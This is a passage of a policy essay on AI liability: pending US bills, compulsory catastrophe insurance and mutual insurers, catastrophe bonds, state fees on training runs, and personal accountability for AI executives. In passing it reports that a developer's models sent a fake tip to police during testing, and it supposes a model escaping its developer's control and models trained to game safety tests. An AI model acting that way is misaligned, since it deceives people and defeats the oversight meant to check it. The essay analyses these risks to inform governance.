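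Bexis (2025), who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, complained that Congress was building on such cases before any court had found a chatbot company liable. The complaint was about the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Senator Hawley's office says the act would classify AI systems as products. Victims could then sue over negligent design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a court could infer a design defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of exactly what was wrong. That inference would help the hospital patients considerably. The act would let individuals, groups of victims, and state and federal attorneys general sue, according to the Senate Judiciary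 Committee.

A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026 would also allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that the bill would override state systems of AI regulation, so developers might gain as well as lose.

Two proposals from October 2026 deal with AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so victims would still have to argue about what was reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible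 for harm even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It is the closest of these proposals to what Weil recommends, at least for compensation.

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, according to *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026).

### The Trump administration's position

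The Trump administration opposes most new AI rules and says existing liability law will keep developers careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that making creators liable is "the best way to guarantee safety" and urged Congress not to give AI companies an exemption. His claim about liability is almost a plain statement of the fourth premise of the skin-in-the-game argument.

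Bessent said the companies wanted a waiver of liability in return for slowing down. In the plan that Bracken quotes, Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked out voluntary standards. That sounds more like the antitrust exemption in Friedman's proposal than a waiver of liability for accidents.

The administration has backed its position with warnings. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. The Force didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so (Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Some executives had also signed safety commitments at the White House in September, which Trump called "morally binding"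 (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), but a promise that is only morally binding gives victims no grounds to sue.

Existing law may not do what Bessent expects of it. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Weil warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil courts and told the Senate hearing in September that judges have long adapted old principles to new situations. But he also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which wouldn't be necessary if existing law already made them pay for the harm they cause.

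The next Congress may be more willing to change the law. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and are preparing bills that include company liability. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will expire in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

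## Compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm

Under any liability rule, a court can't make a developer pay more than the developer owns. A legislature could get around this limit by requiring developers to buy insurance before they train or release a frontier model. This seems at first to conflict with Taleb's rule. Hammurabi's builder, who faced death if his house collapsed and killed its owner, would have taken less care with the foundations if he could have paid an insurer to take the punishment for him.

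An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster charges the developer a premium every year, whether or not the disaster happens, and can charge more if the developer is reckless. The developer then pays in advance, in small amounts, for a loss it could never pay for afterward.

A small developer that owns $1 billion might have a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and might be able to halve that chance by spending $40 million a year on security. Without insurance, it can lose no more than its $1 billion, so the security would save it only $5 million a year on average, and it wouldn't pay for it. If the law makes it buy cover for the whole $20 billion, an insurer that charges exactly the expected loss will charge $200 million a year without the security and $100 million with it, so spending $40 million on security would save the developer $100 million in premiums.

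This works only if the insurer can see what the developer does.

| | Yearly cost without the security | Yearly cost with it | Saving | Worth $40 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |
| Insurer sees everything | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Insurer gives half the discount it should | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million | Yes |
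| Insurer sees nothing | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | No |

In the last row, the developer has less reason to be careful than it had with no insurance. The insurer could make the developer pay the first $1 billion of any loss, which would bring back the $5 million saving. But the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such a deductible is really an absence of insurance. That is true in this example, where the deductible only restores the incentive the developer had without insurance.

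Car insurance shows both effects. Trout cites a 2004 study that found strong evidence that insurance makes drivers less careful. Trout also cites a study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

For a developer with $210 billion, the first row of the table would look different. It could pay for a $20 billion disaster itself, so it already saves the full $100 million in expected losses by halving the risk. An insurance premium can't strengthen that incentive, and will weaken it if the insurer overlooks any of the reduction in risk.

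### When insurers make companies more careful

Insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to make companies more careful outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Trout calls this reduction a net regulatory effect. It is possible only where companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer has better incentives than they do.

The textbook explanation for too little care is a shortage of assets, but Trout expects insurers to help more with other problems, including overconfidence. Insurers routinely deal with rare disasters, and they tend to charge more when the odds are unclear. European law requires them to hold enough money to be 99.5% confident of surviving the next year, so they have to study disasters that a start-up founder might prefer not to think about. But an insurer can meet this requirement while ignoring a disaster with a one in 1,000 chance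 of happening that year.

Insurers may also pay for safety research that developers neglect. If a developer invents a better way to detect deception in its models, its rivals may soon copy it, but an insurer that covers all of them benefits whenever one of them adopts the method. Weil's model, in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is an institute that American car insurers fund to rate the safety of cars. Weil thinks the ratings stay honest because the insurers pay when a car hurts someone. Private bodies that only certify AI developers would have no such stake.

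An insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race to develop AI, and it could slow that race by refusing to cover any developer that falls below a minimum standard. Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone wouldn't slow the race, since each developer would face the same choice as before. Premiums also affect the current year's accounts, which matters to managers who expect to have changed jobs before a disaster happens.

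Trout expects much less from insurance against ordinary product faults, because customers already punish companies for those. Evidence from pollution insurance fits this. Insurance against small, frequent leaks has sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution appears to have made them more careful. The best study, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), looked at underground fuel tanks in a state that closed its public cleanup fund, so owners had to turn to private insurers. Leaks fell by more than 20%, because the insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. But it is harder for an insurer to find out what an AI model will do than to look up the age of a tank.

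Trout lists conditions that help insurers reduce harm. Frontier AI meets some of them.

| Condition | Why it helps | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few customers with large policies | The insurer can afford to inspect each one | Yes |
| Clear and strict liability | Hiding evidence saves the insurer less | Not in the United States |
| A specialized insurer | Its engineers know what to look for | Start-ups only, for smaller harms |
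| Slow change in law and technology | The insurer can learn which precautions work | No |
| A danger that people have already imagined | The insurer can put a price on it | Partly |

People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. The last condition is based on past disasters. Life insurers had thought about pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers hadn't thought about long lockdowns and suffered badly.

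### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest thing to AI insurance with a long record. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw pessimistic lessons from it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). An insurer pays for claims rather than for harm, so it can save money either by preventing break-ins or by making them harder to prove. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers help customers avoid liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. In an earlier study with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from giving recommendations to victims of break-ins, in case a court later saw the recommendations.

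In the hospital accident, the insurer's lawyers might take over the developer's investigation on the first day and ask the engineers to write nothing down. The developer would owe less, and no other developer would learn why the agent used the old password.

Trout agrees that this is the worst way for insurance to fail, and recommends strict liability partly for that reason. If the developer has to pay no matter how careful it was, evidence of carelessness does it less damage. The lawyers could still hide evidence that the model caused the harm.

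Cyber insurers have also done little about catastrophes. Most of their policies have low limits or exclude the largest events, and attackers change their methods faster than insurers can learn which defenses work. Abraham and Schwarcz add that insurers in general often don't cooperate, and that some charge too little to win customers. Insurers entering a new market may do this deliberately, because each customer brings them data about losses. But they can't learn about catastrophes this way, since the first one could ruin them.

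### Trout's mandate

Trout proposes a law that requires insurance only for catastrophic harm to outsiders, with high coverage limits. It would encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. It would also forbid a developer to rely on an insurance company it owns, since the developer would then only be paying itself.

The arithmetic supports having a single insurer. The developer in the earlier example has $210 billion and could halve a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster by spending $5 billion. If it had to carry $20 billion of cover, about the most that private insurers sell to one company, the precaution would reduce its premium by $100 million and save it $1.05 billion in expected losses from its own assets. Together these savings are less than a quarter of the precaution's cost, so the lower premium doesn't change the developer's decision.

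Refusing cover is a much stronger tool. If developers can't legally operate without insurance, a refusal could close a company worth $1.75 trillion, so the company would spend $5 billion on a precaution to stay open. But an insurer can insist on the precaution only if it has no competitors. The precaution reduces an insurer's expected claims by only $100 million, so a rival would cover the developer without it for a $200 million premium.

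A mutual, which its policyholders own, has more reason to insist on precautions than an insurer with outside shareholders. If a disaster at one developer would destroy $4 trillion of value across the industry, halving a 1% chance of it is worth $20 billion to the members together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. The mutual could investigate what went wrong, whereas most lawsuits end in a settlement that lawyers write. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by the same three writers, gives the example of America's first fire mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment.

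AI developers have never seen an AI catastrophe, whereas members of Franklin's fire insurance mutual could see their neighbors' houses burning. If the developers in a mutual are all too optimistic about the risk, it will charge every one of them too little. The mutual would also lack the detachment that makes an insurer a useful judge of other people's risks. Members might agree on weak standards, since a lax rule that applied to all of them would put none at a competitive disadvantage. A government that gave such a body the power to close companies would need to supervise it much as it would a licensing agency.

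Trout works for an AI insurance start-up that Dattani and Kvist helped found, and a law requiring such insurance could bring it customers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trout finished the research before joining, and the company didn't pay for it. Someone writing merely to help an employer also wouldn't argue, as Trout does, that the government has little reason to intervene in the market for smaller AI losses, where start-ups of this kind already sell cover.

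### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has had a compulsory insurance law for nuclear power since 1957. Insurers had been unwilling to cover the new industry, and companies wouldn't build plants without cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators bought $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry, and the law now provides cover in layers.

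| Harm from one accident | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurer |
| Next $15.8 billion or so | The operators of all 95 or so reactors, up to about $166 million for each reactor |
| Everything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody is liable; Congress has promised to consider further help |

Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. The total is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government estimates that Fukushima will cost more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

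The charges have given operators little reason to be careful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) points out that the government's original fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce it only by building a smaller plant. Under the second layer, operators owe the same amount for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. The private insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, gives them more incentive by employing nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusting each premium to what they find. But the premium for a typical site is only a little over $1 million a year, about what a large reactor earns in a day, so even a generous discount is a small reward.

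The plant at Three Mile Island was insured when it had its accident in 1979. Inspections may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can say how many. Safety improved after 1979, when the industry backed its new inspection institute with a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator must join the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect the operator's premiums. The institute once gave the federal regulator information that led to the removal of a plant owner's two top executives. Trout sees this as evidence that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers.

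The nuclear operators' mutual is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because it insures the operators' own plants and not their neighbors. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million for outsiders' claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. The operators had learned that an accident would ruin their own property, but a developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would lose none of its own equipment.

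The nuclear industry's solidarity also discouraged disclosure. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. AI developers that shared a mutual insurer would have the same reason to keep one another's near misses quiet.

Friedman's plan would make rival developers share the cost of a catastrophe. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers under such a plan might form a mutual on their own. Nuclear operators have shared one another's liabilities since 1975 but didn't form an effective mutual until after the accident, so AI developers might also wait until after a catastrophe.

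Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued the cap on liability at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity. The estimates differ because they depend on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Estimating a similar subsidy for AI would involve the same difficulty, with even less evidence.

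So the Act clearly subsidized nuclear power, though perhaps only slightly, and its own charges did little to make plants safer. But it kept insurers' inspectors in the plants and gave victims money that a bankrupt operator couldn't have paid.

Several writers have proposed similar schemes for AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends making developers alone liable for certain AI disasters, without proof of fault but only up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against those disasters. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for frequent smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for rare, severe ones. Unless the government charged careless developers more, the federal reinsurance would repeat the Act's main weakness by protecting developers from the losses that Taleb wants them to bear.

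### The insurance market in 2026

A law requiring developers to buy insurance can work only if insurers are willing to sell it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation from a business's general liability cover if they arise from generative AI. The exclusion is optional, but PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* expects many insurers to adopt it quickly and reports that the Office's forms underlie roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies. The insurer Berkley has gone further by introducing exclusions in several kinds of professional cover for anything involving AI.

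Trout found in 2025 that most small AI losses were probably still insured under policies that didn't mention AI. Most catastrophic losses weren't, because policies already excluded acts resembling war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The new exclusions therefore mainly remove cover for ordinary harm. They could leave the software firm in the hospital accident with no insurance.

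Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about one large loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, which is about what the hospital accident would cost (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). But they can't price the risk of a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance normally relies on losses being independent, as house fires in different cities are, but companies in different cities may all rent the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that AI agents seem to be gaining abilities faster than reliability, so the incidents are becoming more severe.

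Anthropic, a buyer of insurance, warns in its prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have legal reasons to emphasize risks in a prospectus, but insurers say the same. If Congress required $20 billion of cover now, developers might be unable to comply. The law would then act as a ban unless the government provided some of the cover, as it did for nuclear power.

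In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies makes four proposals for building an AI insurance market, including a phased federal backstop modeled on Price-Anderson. Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. This is a reasonable aim for a hospital that would buy a useful agent if it could insure against the agent's mistakes. But it conflicts with the aim of making developers more careful, because cheaper cover reduces their exposure to losses. A backstop could serve both aims only if its price rose with the risk.

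### Raising money beyond private insurers

A catastrophe bond collects money before a disaster. A developer might sell $5 billion of three-year bonds to investors such as pension funds, and a trust would hold the money. The investors would earn ordinary interest plus an extra payment from the developer. If a specified disaster happened within the three years, the trust would use the money to pay victims, and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get their money back. Insurers already sell bonds like this to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

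Reti and Weil (2026) argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that catastrophe bonds could cover what insurers won't and push developers toward tougher safety standards. Investors who thought a developer careless would demand a higher return, and that price would be public. The money would also be available when victims needed it, whereas an insurer might become insolvent. But investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane doesn't usually bring down the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe well might. The market for catastrophe bonds was worth only somewhat more than $50 billion in 2025, so it could cover only a small part of a $2 trillion disaster.

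A government has far more money than private insurers. Under Trout's 2024 plan, a state insurer would charge developers a fee for each large training run and cover disasters that private insurers can't. Officials would estimate the cost of each disaster, and experts, including the developers' own, would be surveyed on how likely it was. If the experts put the chance of a $2 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $2 billion.

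Developers would want to give low estimates. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. They earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 15% of experts to call a disaster likely and 30% do, that 30% earns the bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they believe most others will. The state would also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, which removes the incentive to give low estimates, but a developer could still exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees.

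The fees would help pay for safety research. The state would add most to projects that many developers supported, using this formula:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the state would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million to a project that nobody else wanted, the state would add nothing.

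Trout wants the fee to depend on how much computing power a training run uses, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. If it depended on little else, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a model of the same size, a flaw Trout rightly criticizes in the old nuclear fee. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, but outside experts may know very little about them.

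Carpenter (2026) makes the cheapest proposal, which would raise no money. The government would require insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury publishes a terrorism scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* reports that all but the smallest insurers in the terrorism insurance program have had to answer since 2017, and that at least 90% do. The Treasury sees only combined, anonymous results. In one part of the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers.

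This exercise wouldn't expose developers to any loss, and insurers wouldn't lose money if their estimates were wrong. It would also estimate the cost of a disaster but not its likelihood, and a premium depends on both. Still, it could make the other designs work better. Before September 11, 2001, insurers covered terrorism without thinking much about it, and afterward many refused to cover it at an affordable price. Insurers who had already worked through a hypothetical AI disaster would be less likely to underprice the risk beforehand or to panic afterward.

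### Charging for the risk of extinction

Private insurers have no financial reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

| Design | How it could affect extinction risk |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' mutual | Indirectly, by investigating near misses and refusing cover |
| Catastrophe bonds | Hardly at all, unless a near miss also costs investors money |
| State insurer | Directly, through a fee before training |
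| Pricing exercises | Only by making people think about related disasters |

Trout hopes that private insurance, by preventing smaller disasters, will also help prevent extinction, because the two may share some causes. This is plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control. It is less plausible when a developer can stop clumsy break-ins with a filter instead of retraining the model, because an insurer would give the same discount for the filter as for retraining if both prevented the same claims.

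A mandate could strengthen the connection by covering near misses. Trout's liability proposal counts events that could easily have caused catastrophic losses as disasters, so an insurer would have to pay for the harm they did and would have reason to investigate them. A mutual insurer's staff would also die in a human extinction, so they might refuse to cover a model that frightened them even if its expected claims were low.

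Bond investors would have no such power. A fund manager who thought that AI would either do no harm or kill everyone should be willing to lend at the ordinary rate, since the fund would lose money only if everyone died, and the loss would not matter then.

The state insurer could charge for the risk of extinction, because the developer pays the fee before training begins. The state couldn't pay anyone after an extinction, so this part of the fee would in effect be a tax. At the value per life used for Weil's punitive damages, a one in a million risk of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee, and halving the risk would save the developer $40 billion. A risk of one in 10,000 would add $8 trillion, which no developer could pay, so the fee would amount to a ban.

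As with Weil's juries, the result would then depend heavily on how the state combined the experts' answers. If 99 experts put the risk at zero and one put it at 1%, the average would be one in 10,000, and a state that used it would charge the developer the $8 trillion fee. A state that used the median, which is zero, would charge nothing for the risk of extinction. Trout's survey method encourages experts to answer honestly, but it doesn't determine whether the state should use the average or the median.

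## Holding executives personally accountable

The company pays premiums, fees and damages, and the people who made the decision may hardly notice the loss. If a court fined Anthropic $10 billion, a founder whose 1.4% stake was worth $20 billion would lose about $140 million. An executive who had sold their shares and moved to a rival would lose nothing. Big cases also take years, so many of the shareholders who paid would have bought their shares after the decision.

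Personal accountability puts the penalty on the executive rather than the company. The penalty can be damages, a fine, lost pay, a ban from the industry or prison. Hammurabi's law for builders was an extreme version. American company law mostly protects executives from personal liability.

### How the law shields directors and officers

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, had been grossly negligent in approving its sale at a two-hour meeting. Nobody had shown that they were dishonest, and the sale price was well above the market price. Companies worried that sensible people would refuse to serve on boards. The next year Delaware let companies waive directors' liability for damages caused by carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The waiver covers even gross negligence, but not bad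 faith, disloyalty or knowingly breaking the law. In 2022 Delaware let companies extend the waiver to senior officers, though a company can still sue its own officers for carelessness.

A waiver binds only the company and its shareholders. The patients in the imagined hospital accident never agreed to it, and they could sue an executive who personally took part in the wrong. But Delaware also lets a company indemnify its leaders, paying their legal costs, settlements and damages, if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company, or at least not working against it. An executive who cut a month of testing to beat a competitor would probably qualify.

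D&O insurance covers much of what remains. One part of a typical policy pays executives directly when the company can't, for instance because it is bankrupt or shareholders are suing on its behalf. The policies usually exclude bodily injury claims, which normally fall under the company's general liability cover, and insurers are now narrowing that cover for AI. If the developer had also gone bankrupt, the patients' claims would therefore be among the few that might reach an executive's own money.

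Outside directors of American public companies, meaning those who don't also work there, very rarely pay damages or settlements themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which they had. The best known followed the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

Directors can't waive the duty of oversight, which is named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. They breach it if they make no serious attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. The judge called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. Since 2019 a few claims have got further, including one over Blue Bell, whose ice cream killed three people with listeria while its board had no regular process for discussing food safety, and one over Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's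 directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing because directors owe the duty to the company, not to its victims.

Courts apply directors' duty of oversight mainly to breaches of the law. When Citigroup shareholders claimed that its directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, a Delaware judge dismissed most of the case in 2009 because misjudging a business risk isn't a failure of oversight. Few laws currently specify how safe a frontier model must be, so a board that discussed the danger of a catastrophe every month but still accepted far too much risk would probably have met this duty.

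### Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's filing follows the usual Delaware pattern. The contracts published with it include indemnification and severance agreements, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Companies about to list normally use an indemnification contract to commit themselves to the indemnification that the law permits. Sellers notes that the filing also discloses rising D&O costs.

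As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is unusual in asking its directors to consider outsiders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites a Delaware ruling from July, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which held that directors of an ordinary company must focus solely on stockholders' wealth. The duty of Anthropic's directors to balance different interests protects them if they vote for an expensive delay much more than it exposes them to liability if they vote against one. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, Delaware law doesn't treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty when the director had no conflict of interest, so the waiver and the indemnity still apply. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over the balance only if they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, which is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's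 offer price.

Dismissal is the more realistic sanction. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust overseeing Anthropic's mission directly elects three of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote for another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board.

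### The responsible corporate officer

American food and drug law can hold an executive criminally liable for failing to stop a violation, even if he took no part in it. In 1970 federal inspectors told John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, about unsanitary conditions in its Philadelphia warehouse. They later found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park asked his staff, who told him that the manager there was dealing with it, but the next inspection found rats again. A jury convicted Park, he was fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show only that he had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

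Later penalties have been heavier. Two executives each got three months in jail after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, though prosecutors didn't show that either executive knew the eggs were contaminated. Blue Bell's former president pleaded guilty to a similar misdemeanor in 2023 and paid $100,000.

The doctrine makes the person in charge directly liable, and a company can't serve a jail sentence for them. But prosecutors rarely use it, and there is little evidence of how much it deters. It also applies only when a law defines an offense. Food law forbids selling contaminated food, and inspectors can easily recognize signs of contamination, such as rats. Before prosecutors could use the doctrine against an AI executive, a legislature would have to define an equally clear offense, such as releasing a model without the tests that the law requires.

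### Signatures and named managers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report. They must confirm that the report contains no material falsehood that they know of and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Willfully signing a false certification carries up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic's leaders now have to sign these reports too, so concealing a serious incident from investors in one could put them personally at risk.

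Signing a report makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance and gives them a reason to make their subordinates sign for their own parts of it. Even so, the first big prosecution under the act failed. Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a hospital company with a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and several testified against him, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

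Cohen, Dey and Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that companies manipulated their accounts less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but did more to improve their results in other ways, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act included many other reforms, so this isn't a clean test of requiring executives to sign off on the accounts. But an AI executive who had to certify test results could respond similarly, by training the model to do well on the tests.

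Britain took a broader approach for its banks in 2016. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a regulator must approve each senior manager before they start, and a signed statement sets out their responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of who is in charge of what. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had. The bank can't pay a manager's fine, and managers can't insure against fines.

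The case closest to AI involves software. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without properly checking them.

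In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behavior, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. There have been only a few penalties, which could mean that managers are behaving better or that cases are hard to prove. The change in British law is still the most relevant precedent for AI, because it settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Anthropic may have partly done this, since Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, finds that its filing shows who can pause a release. Sharma advises investors to test whether that person could still do so after the company missed a revenue target.

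### Taking pay back and paying it late

A clawback makes executives return pay they have already received. Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover bonuses based on financial results that later turn out to be wrong. The rule goes back three years and applies whether or not the executive was at fault. The company can't reimburse the executive or pay for insurance against the loss. But only an accounting correction triggers the rule, so an executive at an AI company whose model shut down twelve hospitals could keep the full bonus if the company had recorded its profits correctly.

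After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back or canceled well over $100 million of two executives' pay. A federal regulator later fined the former chief executive, John Stumpf, $17.5 million and banned him from banking, but no American regulator has that power over AI executives.

Clawing back salaries and bonuses would barely affect the founders of AI companies. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which is less than a thousandth of what his shares are worth. A useful clawback would have to include money from share sales, such as the $280 million that each Anthropic founder took out in the company's public offering.

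Money that an executive has spent or given away is hard to recover, so it may be easier to delay the payment. From 2016, British rules made senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, though regulators shortened the wait in 2025. Deferred pay keeps executives exposed after they leave, when a hidden risk may turn into a loss.

Deferred pay in shares still rewards gambling. If the company instead owes the executive a fixed sum, as it would a lender, the executive gains nothing extra when a gamble succeeds and loses when the company fails. Economists call this inside debt. Edmans and Liu (2011) point out in *Inside Debt* that it also gives managers a reason, which a judgment-proof company lacks, to care how much is left after a failure.

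Suppose a developer with $210 billion owes an executive $50 million, and the executive ranks equally with the victims of a disaster. If there are no other creditors, the executive's loss depends on the harm as follows.

| Harm | Share of each claim that the developer can pay | Executive's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 100% | Nothing |
| $400 billion | 52% | $24 million |
| $2 trillion | 10% | $45 million |
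| $16 trillion | 1% | $49 million |

The executive cares whether a disaster costs $400 billion or $2 trillion, but hardly at all whether it costs $2 trillion or $16 trillion.

The evidence from banks is encouraging. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt, such as pensions, relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and did better in the crisis. Shareholdings alone had shown no such benefit. The debt may not have caused the difference, because cautious people may prefer pensions to shares and cautious banks may prefer to pay that way. But the finding is consistent with the evidence from New England in the 1870s, where bankers took less risk when they were liable for their banks' debts.

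The amount an executive would need to forfeit in a disaster depends on how many shares they have. In the earlier choice between a steady and a fast plan, a shareholder accepted up to a 29% chance of disaster, when 12% was best for everyone. To lower that limit to 12%, an executive would have to forfeit $200 per share. For someone with 100,000 shares, that is $20 million of deferred pay, which a large company could easily arrange. For a founder with 240 million shares, it is $48 billion, more than the shares are worth. It would be simpler to give executives fewer shares.

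### What laws and proposals for AI would do

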